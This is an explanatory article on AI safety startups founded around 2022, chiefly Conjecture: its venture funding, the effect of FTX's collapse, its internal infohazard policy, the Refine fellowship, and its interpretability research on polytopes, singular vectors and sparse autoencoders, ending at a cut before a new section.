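# Conjecture and other AI safety startups of 2022 that changed course or closed

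## The safety organizations founded after 2020 and the conditions they faced

An AI safety startup is a young organization, for-profit or nonprofit, founded to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. A few dozen new safety groups appeared between 2021 and 2023, and several later changed their plans, shrank or closed. Conjecture, a London company that launched in April 2022, began with research on the inner workings of language models, switched to a different way of building AI, and wound down in 2026.

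AI safety research tries to prevent advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, either because they pursue aims their developers did not intend or because people misuse them. Technical researchers study and modify the systems themselves, while others work on policy, law and public advocacy. Since 2020 much of the technical work has concerned large language models, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models predict text by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model assigns a high probability to the true continuation, and further training turns the predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Programmers do not write the rules that determine the finished model's answers, so its developers cannot simply look up why it behaves as it does or what it will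 do in a new situation.

### The founding wave

The field grew slowly until about 2020. A September 2025 list of technical safety groups has 69 distinct entries, of which 16 were founded before 2021 and 33 from 2021 to 2023. The 33 include Anthropic, now one of the leading AI developers, and the nonprofit Redwood Research (both 2021), the Center for AI Safety and Conjecture (both 2022), and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models (2023). They also include university groups and training programs, so the number of startups is smaller. But the list favors groups that people could still find in 2025, so the true number of groups founded in those years was probably higher.

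GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in mid-2020, was one reason new safety organizations formed. It could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and much of its advantage over its predecessor came from its larger size. People who worried about advanced AI could now see a plausible way to build it, and they had a concrete system to study. In July 2020 a group of volunteers formed EleutherAI on the chat platform Discord to build an open version. Two of its founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, later co-founded Conjecture. EleutherAI released a series of models that anyone could download, and the largest, with 20 billion parameters, came out in February 2022. Small teams with no ties to OpenAI could then study the inner workings of a fairly capable model.

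Expected timelines for powerful AI also grew shorter. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2014) had assumed that work to reduce these risks would span decades. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which was then about 25 years away. Someone who in 2022 expected human-level AI within ten years had much less reason to spend five years training in an established laboratory.

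The Future Fund, a philanthropic body funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in late February 2022. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* set a target of at least $100 million in the first year and in principle up to $1 billion, with the safe development of AI among several areas of interest. By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). AI accounted for 76 of these but only $20 million, about 15 percent of the total value.

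Both the size and the speed of the funding were unusual. The fund gave more than a hundred outside "regrantors" budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and typically reviewed and approved their proposals within 72 hours. Sixty of the 76 AI awards came from these proposals. Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of language models, received $5 million. More than twenty university students each received between $3,000 and $20,000 for a summer of research, mostly on AI safety.

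The fund also tried to attract founders from outside the existing circle, but it did not find many in those few months. Its open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and it funded 69. Staff had hoped for technology entrepreneurs who had read about long-term risks and wanted to start something. Most of the applications that interested them came instead from people who already worked in the fund's areas or belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

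Some safety companies could also raise venture capital. Conjecture, for example, named Bankman-Fried among its investors at launch. The field was tiny, with about 300 full-time technical researchers and another 100 people in non-technical work in 2022. A startup with ten researchers employed about three percent of the technical researchers, which helps explain why founders might have thought they could influence the field.

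### Two shocks in November 2022

FTX collapsed first, in November 2022. The staff of its charity, the Future Fund, resigned on November 10 (Reynolds, 2022) or November 11, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy (American Bankruptcy Institute, 2023). Prosecutors accused Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, of taking billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at a hedge fund he owned, and a jury convicted him a year later. The Future Fund had awarded $160 million by September 1 (Fortune, 2022). Some of that money had not reached the recipients, and the departing staff warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments.

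The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes recipients who were still in difficulty months later. Some had no funding. Others had the money but feared that FTX's new managers, who were recovering assets for creditors, would force them to repay it, and some faced an ethical dilemma. A small organization in any of these positions had to reconsider how long its cash would last at its current rate of spending.

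The field lost more in grants that were never made than in grants that failed. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that funding fell short of what people had expected a year earlier by several hundred million dollars a year on average. That figure covers every cause the fund supported. If AI had kept its 15 percent share, its part of the shortfall would have been in the tens of millions, which is still a lot for a field of 400 people. Two smaller funds that supported similar work later reported gaps of roughly $450,000 and $550,000 a month. The field came to depend heavily on one donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so startups whose plans did not suit that donor had few others to ask. In 2026 it probably supplied well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety.

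On November 30, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* dates the AI boom from that release and links the boom to both economic growth and security concerns around the world. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. The sudden interest in language models gave safety work a much larger audience, but it also meant that a small company could no longer stand out by training one. Early in 2023, EleutherAI became a formal nonprofit and shifted toward interpretability and alignment, partly because so many others now wanted to train and release language models.

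In 2023 the British and American governments each set up an AI safety institute, and the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI started work. This gave people who wanted to reduce AI risk a serious political alternative to technical research.

The latest full count of the AI safety field, from September 2025, has about 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 three years before. These figures are rough because they rest on web searches and on guesses from organizations' websites. They leave out many academics who work on the same problems without calling it AI safety, and include some people who work mostly on other things. The count credits the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley with 10 people, but a researcher there put the number of technical staff at about 18. At a Cambridge center with 25 people on the list, a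 member of staff thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reached a lower figure from a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies, suggesting that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Training fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, but nobody knows how many of them will find jobs in the field.

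### Pivot, closure and fading

An organization's research agenda is the set of problems and methods it has publicly committed to working on. A pivot is a deliberate change of agenda, product or field by an organization that continues to operate. An outsider can identify a pivot from two dated public statements by the organization, one for each direction, or from a clear break in what it publishes or sells. A shift of emphasis within the old agenda is not a pivot, and neither is a founder leaving to do something else, unless the organization follows.

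Closure means that the organization stops operating. The usual evidence is an announcement or a company register entry showing liquidation or dissolution. A company may end its research and let its staff go long before it is legally dissolved. When the dates differ, the date the work ended matters more for judging a research agenda.

It is harder to establish that an organization has faded. It has not announced that it is closing, but for a year or more it has published nothing, advertised no jobs and not updated its website, and its former staff list other employers. A company that keeps its research private, or has turned to consulting for a few clients, looks much the same from outside. A judgment that an organization has faded is therefore provisional, because one new paper can overturn it.

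The same event can be classified differently depending on who keeps the list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000 and one of the oldest groups in the field, appears twice in the 2025 count, as a technical organization that closed in 2024 and as a non-technical advocacy group that began that year. Anyone who read only the technical list would record a closure, though the institute had pivoted. Neither a closure nor a pivot necessarily means failure. An organization may pivot because it quickly found that its first idea was wrong, which research is supposed to allow.

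### Course-setting and the claim about newcomers

In a 2014 essay, Ord considered when, in the decades before a danger arrives, an hour of work against it does the most good. One reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. For example, a researcher might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer, then learn that AI was not the main danger, that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. If she had waited, she would have known better what to work on.

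Other considerations favor an early start. Some research has to go through many stages, each dependent on the one before. Training and better organization bring benefits for longer if they come sooner, and early recruits can bring in others. The last reason is course-setting, which Ord uses to mean both working out a better direction for a whole effort and getting the people involved to switch to it. Here it means influencing which problems and methods researchers in a field pursue, as opposed to solving problems within the field.

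Simple arithmetic shows why the date of a change in direction matters, though Ord gives no formula. Suppose 400 people will work on a problem for twenty years, and a change of direction would make each year of their work ten percent more valuable. The change is worth 800 person-years if it comes at the start, but only 40 if it comes with one year left. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could have ten times as much.

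Those ratios assumed that most of the risk lay decades away. With a shorter forecast, course-setting has less of an advantage because there is less future work to redirect. A later addition to the essay, which Ord credits to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, gives another reason for direct work. If the danger comes early, few people will have worked on it by then, so each extra hour of direct work matters more, and some of it is worth doing now as a hedge. Ord also allowed that direct research can help set a course by showing whether a risk is credible or by winning academic respect for the subject. A startup in 2022 could reasonably cite Ord in support of either course-setting or direct research.

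The history of these startups bears on the claim that a newcomer can redirect a field by founding an organization. Anyone who starts a company around a new agenda, when an existing team would have hired them, is betting on some version of that claim. The bet succeeds if researchers or funders elsewhere take up the organization's problem or method and would otherwise have done something different. The uptake is publicly visible, because other groups cite the work, build on it, or write it into their own plans. It is much harder to tell whether they would have taken up the same problem or method anyway, particularly in a field this small, where people read each other's drafts and often reach the same idea within months.

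## Conjecture's founding plan: research funded by venture capital

Two of Conjecture's three founders came from EleutherAI, the volunteer group that built open language models. Connor Leahy had a computer science degree and had held a day job for most of EleutherAI's existence. Sid Black was the technical lead of EleutherAI's effort to train larger models. The third founder, Gabriel Alfour, had run Marigold, a firm of more than thirty people that developed core software for the Tezos cryptocurrency network. Most of the early staff also came from EleutherAI, though some, such as Adam Shimi, had been independent researchers.

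Accounts differ on whether Conjecture began in 2021 or 2022. The company announced its launch on April 8, 2022. In adamShimi's *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022), a question-and-answer session that Shimi opened on the forum LessWrong the next day, Leahy wrote that Conjecture had been in the making for close to a year. Two anonymous critics later dated its founding to late 2021, when it had a team of four. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a summary of British company-register data, gives March 9, 2022 as the date of incorporation.

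The announcement named seven investors: Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos; and Sam Bankman-Fried. Conjecture received roughly $10 million in 2022, most of it from commercial investors.

The company set out to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Alignment Forum's *Conjecture (org)* lists its initial research directions as new ways of reasoning about large language models, mechanistic interpretability that would scale to large systems, and the history and philosophy of alignment. The founders thought the field undervalued these directions. Leahy wrote that Conjecture would not be doing anything new if it worked only on what most researchers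 already favored.

### The case for a company

The case for a for-profit company started from Leahy's view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, might be only five years away. In a 2022 podcast interview, he said that even a 30 percent chance of this was enough to plan around. Nobody knew which approach to alignment would work, so the founders wanted many small teams to try different ones at once. Leahy hoped that within five years Conjecture would be able to spend a billion dollars on teams of three to ten people, each with its own line of research.

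The founders wanted an eight-figure sum to start with, but the charitable funds that supported AI safety mostly gave small or medium-sized grants and hesitated to back unproven teams. Leahy also found that these funds attached more conditions to their money than Silicon Valley investors did.

Conjecture planned to sustain its funding by selling products. It would train its own language models for research, and a largely separate group would build subscription software on top of them. Leahy expected the product work to be easy, because existing models could already support far more products than anyone had built. Having products would also appeal to more investors, so the founders could choose those who supported the mission.

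The last step was to keep the founders in control. They held a supermajority of the voting shares and meant to keep it even if the company went public. Leahy had the only seat on the board and would have a triple vote if the board grew. Investors therefore could not order Conjecture to drop its research.

Voting control protects founders from their existing investors, but a company that spends more than it earns has to raise more money, and new investors can refuse. Asked how soon the investors would expect a profit, Leahy gave no date and said they cared more about progress. The anonymous critics argued in 2023 that many of the backers had little interest in alignment, so Conjecture would need a credible path to profit before it could raise much more.

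### Objections at the launch

The AI safety researcher Ethan Perez asked why Conjecture needed products. He said that donor money from sources such as FTX seemed abundant, that products took a lot of work, and that profitable ones could speed up the race between AI companies. Leahy replied that the FTX Future Fund had not existed when the founders started raising money. He said the choice depended on circumstances, and that $200 million a year from Open Philanthropy and FTX for alignment work would change the strategy. He did not expect products to compete with research for staff, or to require models more capable than the best available.

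The reply about the race was incomplete, because a company that stays behind the most advanced models can still show other investors how much money there is in language models. Leahy thought many companies could make large profits from existing models without competing with one another. If he was right, that was also a reason for more money to flow into AI.

Another questioner pointed out that Conjecture's website called it an AGI company, and asked how it would convince rivals that it was not competing with them. Leahy conceded that the wording was overzealous and promised to change it. He had no concrete proposal for proving the company's intentions beyond stating them and acting accordingly. He said people in the field had liked the interpretability plans, but some had raised concerns about the for-profit status, the research directions and the founders' history at EleutherAI. He considered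 the field's approval useful evidence but did not think it should be decisive.

Perez also asked why the founders had not joined an existing organization, which would already have had large models and the computers to run them. Leahy answered that they would have had to compromise on their agenda, because they could not bring a new way of thinking about GPT models to an established laboratory and expect a team to work on it. The main attraction of a startup was therefore the freedom to choose a direction, but the founders had to build much of what an established laboratory would have given them and find the money for it.

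Founder control also raised the question of who would check the founders. One participant asked what would keep Conjecture loyal to humanity's interests if it were the first to build a safe AGI. Leahy said that no reliable mechanism could guarantee this. He offered his record and a pledge to remain in control of the company, which would do little to reassure people who were worried about him having that control.

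### Secrecy by default

Conjecture, unlike EleutherAI, would keep its models and research private by default. Leahy denied that this was a reversal, since EleutherAI had never promised to publish everything, but he admitted that an open community found it hard to contain a dangerous discovery. Nobody can take back an idea once it has spread, and research on making a model more understandable or obedient can also reveal how to make it more powerful.

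Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published on July 29, 2022, turned this caution into rules. It covered only information that could speed up progress toward AGI, such as code or techniques that train networks faster. Staff also had to conceal the company's interest in using a published technique for that purpose, because revealing it might draw attention to the technique.

Conjecture kept secrets from its own staff because a leak becomes more likely as more people know a secret. If each of *n* people keeps every secret with probability *p*, and their lapses are independent, the chance that nothing leaks is *p* to the power *n*. With 30 people, Conjecture put that chance at 74 percent when each person is 99 percent reliable, 21 percent at 95 percent, and 4 percent at 90 percent. If five people know a secret and each is 95 percent reliable, the chance is 77 percent.

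Conjecture classed every project as secret, private or public. Each secret project had a written list of the people who knew about it, who could include outsiders. Colleagues not on the list could learn only that someone worked on secret projects. Private information could circulate within named groups, such as the staff of Conjecture and Redwood Research. Anyone could hear about a public project.

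Leahy was the "appointed infohazard coordinator" and had access to every secret and private project. Alfour, Black and Shimi were next in line for the role, in that order. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. To add someone to the list of people who knew a secret, members consulted the project leader and gave everyone already on the list a chance to object. Leahy settled disagreements and could veto even a unanimous choice.

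Opening a project up was harder. A secret project could become private only if all its members and the coordinator agreed. A private project could become public only if all its members agreed and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved. Conjecture was considering the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth for this role, but had not yet confirmed anyone.

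Conjecture would immediately fire any employee who deliberately leaked a secret. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, and the others who knew the secret could see his reasoning. Alfour would judge any accusation against Leahy. The company mainly aimed to prevent accidental leaks and left defense against spies to other rules. It advised staff to share secrets by word of mouth, to remember that online documents keep deleted text, and not to boast to romantic partners. It also recognized that secrecy could isolate people, particularly at a young company where many employees had moved from abroad and socialized mostly with colleagues. To reduce this risk, it considered making sure everyone had some work that wasn't secret.

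Readers of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* on LessWrong saw practical problems. A commenter from Lightcone, which runs the forum, worried that no one else would know everything Leahy knew, so he would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with. The commenter suggested that at least two people should know every secret. The commenter also expected unanimous decisions and outside reviewers to slow research, and proposed deadlines for the coordinator's replies, some of them same-day.

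The critics of 2023 were more worried about accountability, because employees who did not know what much of the company was doing could not judge its strategy or tell whether it was adding to the danger it had set out to reduce. They also noted that the owners could overturn the policy, which made it a weak guarantee against commercial pressure. These are reasonable objections to the policy's design, though they do not establish that Leahy misused his position. Outsiders can hardly assess the policy's benefits, because they cannot examine what remains secret.

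One drawback of Conjecture's caution about sharing research was visible before the company had published any rules for it. At the launch session, a participant asked whether interpretability tools built for current models would also work on more general systems. Leahy said yes, but that the reasons might be too dangerous to share before an internal review. Another reader later asked what the review had concluded, and nobody replied. A young organization that wants others to take up its ideas has to show them its reasons, so withholding those reasons makes it harder to set a direction for others, even when the caution is justified.

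### Refine

Conjecture also tried to produce new lines of research outside its own staff. Shimi created Refine, a three-month paid program for conceptual alignment researchers, who try to clarify the problem and formulate solutions. Most of the field's growth was in experimental work. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, he argued that many people wrongly believed conceptual research required advanced mathematics and philosophy or a background in machine learning. Newcomers who started on their own got almost no feedback, and other training programs usually placed them under established researchers who already had their own research directions.

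The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable funder of AI safety work, paid for the first cohort, which ran from August to October 2022. Shimi chose five people, looking for persistence, resourcefulness and unusual ways of thinking more than for experience. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment mainly on their own, and one was fairly new to the subject. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. They received travel, housing and a stipend, and did not have to work on Conjecture's agenda.

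The program opened with two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study. Participants spent the next ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback and writing up the results. Shimi mentored them as a generalist, hoping to find the value and the flaws in almost any approach without steering people toward his own.

He had wanted independent researchers with radically different agendas, but he reported in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) that none of the five participants met this standard. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly.

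The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment. In a leaving survey, all five said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. People tend to answer such surveys generously, particularly after three months together with their expenses paid. But three months is a very short time to invent a research agenda, and one reader told Shimi that even a well-run program should be expected to produce few genuinely new directions. With five participants and no comparison group, Refine provides little evidence about whether a longer program could work.

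Shimi mostly blamed the way he had run it. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong), so he had no chance of attracting, say, a linguist or a sociologist. The Future Fund's open call had a similar problem. Shimi also thought that each participant lacked at least one trait needed for independent research, such as a tolerance for its financial and emotional strain. He thought he should have started with a broad survey of the field and more exercises in finding flaws in existing theories.

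Shimi decided against a second cohort, partly because MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, was already training people well. He had also come to doubt the goal of recruiting researchers in the hope that they would find the right direction. He argued that this leaves the hard question to them, and that it makes more sense when there are decades for it to produce results. Ord's case for early growth depended on much the same condition. Shimi expected much less time and had his own ideas about why alignment was hard, so he chose to work on those.

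### The founders' verdict after eight months

On November 23, 2022, twelve days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, assessed the company's first eight months. They concluded that most of its work had made no meaningful progress on alignment. The interpretability research had found little practical use so far, and a popular essay on language models had not helped experienced researchers. The company had built good tools for running and studying models, but the founders saw these only as a means to later progress.

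Conjecture had published its infohazard policy partly to get others to adopt or improve on it, so uptake was a direct test of the company's influence. Many people praised the policy, but no other organization had publicly committed to anything similar, and the founders knew of only one that had done so privately. Only four months had passed, however, which is not long for an organization to rewrite its rules.

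Fundraising was among the most damaging mistakes. Although Conjecture had argued for venture capital in April, it gave priority to established funders of alignment research. In August it discussed its plans with about fifteen of the Future Fund's regrantors. According to the critics, Conjecture wanted a large investment from people sympathetic to effective altruism, and the attempt mostly failed. The search took much of the senior staff's time, and for a few months the company shaped its research to be easy for funders to understand, which slowed the work. Leahy and colleagues later thought they should have started on products earlier and concentrated on venture investors.

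They had also polished their papers for too long, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. They now planned to work in much shorter cycles and publish rougher results, except where the infohazard policy applied. The interpretability team had already tried the faster method and reported learning more in two months than in the previous six.

The shortage of money also changed the research plan. In April, the founders' reason for raising venture capital had been to fund many teams at once. They still believed that the field needed many different approaches, but they could no longer afford to pursue them all and decided to concentrate on a single unifying agenda. By November, the company was narrowing its research while building a product team, to be spun out as Lemma Labs, that would test a series of demonstrations with outside users.

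Conjecture also began to support training programs run by others. It became the fiscal sponsor of a London cohort of MATS and of ARENA, a program that teaches the engineering skills needed for alignment research. A fiscal sponsor receives and manages a project's money so that the organizers do not have to set up their own legal entity. The founders called this support a bright spot, though they did not count it as direct progress on alignment. They had at first doubted that cooperation could achieve much, but other laboratories had proved more willing to cooperate than expected, and the founders now hoped that public debates could change what researchers worked on.

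The retrospective's candor impressed Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, who agreed that Conjecture had not yet reached the core of the problem. Ben Pace of Lightcone said the team was far more competent and focused on alignment than he had expected, but he thought the products might be "the beginning of the end". He worried that they could add to the excitement about AI, and that the company might need three to five years of concentrated effort to become clearly profitable, with little attention left for alignment. Those could be all the years left on the timeline Leahy had used to justify the company.

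## Conjecture's research on interpreting language models

Most of Conjecture's technical work in 2022 was in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behavior. As a language model processes a word, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. A list of 256 numbers can be treated as a point in a 256-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Interpretability researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something a person would recognize, such as a reference to fire.

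Each neuron supplies one number in the list. Many neurons respond to more than one feature, contrary to the simplest hypothesis, that each neuron represents one. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. It also describes a neuron in the language model GPT-2 that responds to commas in lists, to words such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

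### Superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained very small networks on artificial data and found that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, a phenomenon they called superposition.

Suppose a layer with two neurons must store three features. Each feature can be represented by an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between the arrows: f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2) and f₃ = (−½, −√3/2). A feature's strength is read by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow and adding the results. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The two false readings are interference, which occurs because the arrows are not at right angles. A ReLU, a function in many networks that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns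 the readings into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct.

Features interfere with each other when several occur together. If the first and second both have strength 1, the readings after the ReLU are ½, ½ and 0, so both features are read at half strength. If the second has a strength of only 0.4, its reading is −0.1 before the ReLU, which sets it to 0. If all three are at full strength, the arrows cancel and the activations are zero. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. This is plausible for language, since a given sentence involves very few of the subjects a model represents.

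Neither neuron in the example corresponds to a single feature, because the first changes with all three features and the second with two of them. Many standard methods for finding features would also fail here, because they return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, and this layer has three features in two dimensions.

### The polytope lens

The polytope paper had eleven authors, including all three of Conjecture's founders. It began with a problem in the idea that each feature is a direction. In a linear network, doubling the activations in one layer would double the final scores and leave the network's answer unchanged. But when Black and colleagues scaled up the activations that a picture of a cougar produced in an image classifier, the answer changed to cheetah. A direction keeps its meaning only over some range of activation sizes, and they wanted to know what determines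 that range.

They looked to the ReLUs for an answer. Suppose one layer computes h = ReLU(Wx + b) and the next computes y = Vh + c. For any input x, each neuron in the first layer is either on (above zero) or off. Let M be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Then

y = VMWx + VMb + c.

As long as the same neurons stay on, the two layers together act as a single linear map plus a constant. Each neuron switches on or off at a flat boundary in the space of inputs. These boundaries divide the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes, and the network applies a different linear map in each.

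The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so there are far too many to study individually. Black and colleagues gave each one a "spline code", a string of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. The codes of two polytopes that share a boundary differ in one digit, so the network usually processes inputs on either side of the boundary in nearly the same way. A group of neighboring polytopes could serve as the basic unit of meaning.

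Mathematicians and machine-learning theorists had known about these regions for years. Conjecture asked whether the regions correspond to meanings, and tested three predictions.

The team first predicted that small regions would each have one meaning, even where neurons have several. They grouped nearby activations with a clustering algorithm, and most groups had a single theme, such as one kind of animal, strings of DNA letters or a particular emotion. Grouping the spline codes also worked. But a standard method for finding directions also produced mostly single-meaning results in GPT-2, so this experiment did not show that polytopes were better than directions.

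They also expected more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To measure this, they counted the digits that differed between two images' spline codes and divided by the distance between the images' activations. Boundaries were denser between classes than within them in the trained classifier, but not in an untrained one. The effect was statistically very clear (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶) but small. It grew in later layers, which would make sense if early layers mostly detect lines and curves that many kinds of object share.

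The last prediction was about the cougar problem. If polytopes determine the range over which a direction keeps its meaning, the classifier's answer should change where polytope boundaries are dense. Black and colleagues found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway between the normal activations and the origin. But when they scaled activations up, the answer often changed where there were few boundaries, so at best the boundaries marked the lower end of the range.

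The method replaced directions that might be valid everywhere with a vast number of local descriptions, and Black and colleagues said they were not sure the gain justified the change. They also had not worked out how to apply the method to attention, which a language model uses to combine information from different words. Their clustering method put each activation into exactly one group, as if only one feature could be present at a time. They noted that a better method would allow several, and some of the same people built one before the end of the year.

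### Reading words from weight matrices

In November 2022 Conjecture researchers tried a different approach by examining a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Unlike activations, weights don't change with each input, so a researcher can inspect them without running the model on large amounts of text.

Language models store most of their weights in matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix W into three others:

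W = U S Vᵀ.

The columns of V are input directions at right angles to each other, the columns of U are output directions at right angles to each other, and S has the singular values s₁, s₂ and so on along its diagonal, largest first. The same equation as a sum is

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the part of the input that lies along v, multiplies it by s, and outputs that amount of u. The terms with the largest singular values have the greatest effect.

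The researchers used the model's own last step to read these directions as words. All the layers read from and write to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, which the last step converts into a score for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The same step can convert a singular vector of the same length into scores. Others had already used this method on activations and on the weights of single neurons. Conjecture applied it to singular vectors and looked at the highest-scoring words.

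The lists of top words were often easy to label. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, one attention component near the end had separate directions for writing, recordings, journals and social media. Random matrices produced no such themes. The researchers labeled 960 directions by hand in about six hours, counting a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80 percent of its top words shared a theme. Most directions in the late layers met this standard, but few did in the earliest layers.

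Hand labeling would have taken hundreds of hours for a larger model, so the researchers also had GPT-3 propose a theme for each list and then check its proposals in a separate step. Across three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-3 found themes in roughly 40 to 50 percent of directions in some layers and 80 to 90 percent in others. These figures are probably too high, because GPT-3 tended to produce themes for meaningless lists and the second step caught only some of them. GPT-3 also found about as many themes among directions with smaller singular values as among those with larger ones, whereas people found fewer.

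As a stronger test, the researchers changed the model by subtracting one term, sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, from a weight matrix, which removes one direction and leaves the others intact. When they removed a direction associated with fire, the model became much less likely to write "fire" after a prompt that called for it. Removing other directions had less effect, and removing one for ice made "fire" more likely. But removing a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behavior, because many layers contribute to each prediction.

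Readers pointed out two mathematical problems with the work. First, if two singular values are equal, rotating the two pairs of singular vectors by the same angle gives an equally valid decomposition. If the values are nearly equal, a little noise in the weights can mix the directions, and one of the attention matrices Conjecture displayed had many similar values. The second problem was superposition. The SVD's directions must be at right angles, and it cannot return more of them than the matrix has independent dimensions, which was 64 for each attention component in GPT-2 medium. It would therefore miss at least one of the three features in the two-neuron example.

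Researchers still use the technique. *Beyond Components*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, used singular directions to separate different computations within one attention component. A 2026 conference paper, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, offered the decomposition as an alternative that takes less computation than methods that require training an extra network. The similarity to Conjecture's work is weak evidence of its influence, since the SVD is among the most common tools in applied mathematics.

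### The sparse autoencoder report

One reader of the SVD work had suggested sparse coding, which describes each data point as a combination of a few items from a long list. Conjecture's interpretability team was already working on it. In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* that a very simple version of the method worked on artificial data.

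A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features. It has two parts. The encoder takes a list of activations x and computes the strength of each possible feature:

c = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ).

The decoder tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

x̂ = Dc.

Each column of D is the direction of one feature and has length 1. D may have many more columns than x has numbers, so researchers can use the autoencoder to look for features in superposition. They call D a dictionary.

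Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = (1/h)‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J)(|c₁| + … + |c_J|).

Here h is the number of activations and J is the number of features in the dictionary. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses α to set the balance between accurate reconstruction and sparsity.

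Sharkey and colleagues needed data whose true features they already knew, so they chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the features. Each data point combined about five of them, at strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They gave the autoencoder only the combined data points.

For each true feature, they found the most similar column of D, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way. They averaged these scores over all 512 features. With α between about 0.03 and 0.3, the autoencoder recovered almost all of the true features. It also worked when the dictionary had up to eight times as many entries as there were true features. This success was not certain in advance, because an autoencoder can rebuild the data accurately with the wrong features,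 as some did when α was too small.

Results on a real language model were much less clear. The team trained a six-layer model with 31 million parameters and applied the method to its activations. Nobody knew the model's true features, so the team relied on indirect signs that had worked on the artificial data. One was whether autoencoders of different sizes found the same features, but the average similarity between their features never rose above about 0.4. Another was unused dictionary entries, which would suggest that a dictionary was larger than necessary. None appeared, even with 102,400 entries.

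Taken literally, this meant that the model held more than 100,000 features in a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues called the evidence very weak, but warned that if the result was correct, extracting the features of a large model might cost more than training it. In a later review of the report, Sharkey regretted publishing the number because many readers took it too seriously. Sharkey strongly suspected that the team had not trained the autoencoders for long enough.

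The review also found that the loss wrongly divided the penalty by J. This weakens the penalty as the dictionary grows, when a larger dictionary needs a stronger one, and it made a good value of α harder to find. A more basic flaw is that the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong each feature is. Suppose a single feature has a true strength of 2 and the loss for a guess g is (2 − g)² + g. The loss is lowest at g = 1.5, because the smaller penalty outweighs the added error.

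The founders had decided that autumn to publish rougher results sooner, and this report resulted from that policy. It was labelled preliminary and published without code. The anonymous critics of 2023 thought Conjecture's research was low quality, but the quick release of this report helped because other groups could start work on the idea months before anyone had made it reliable.

### What other researchers did with the idea

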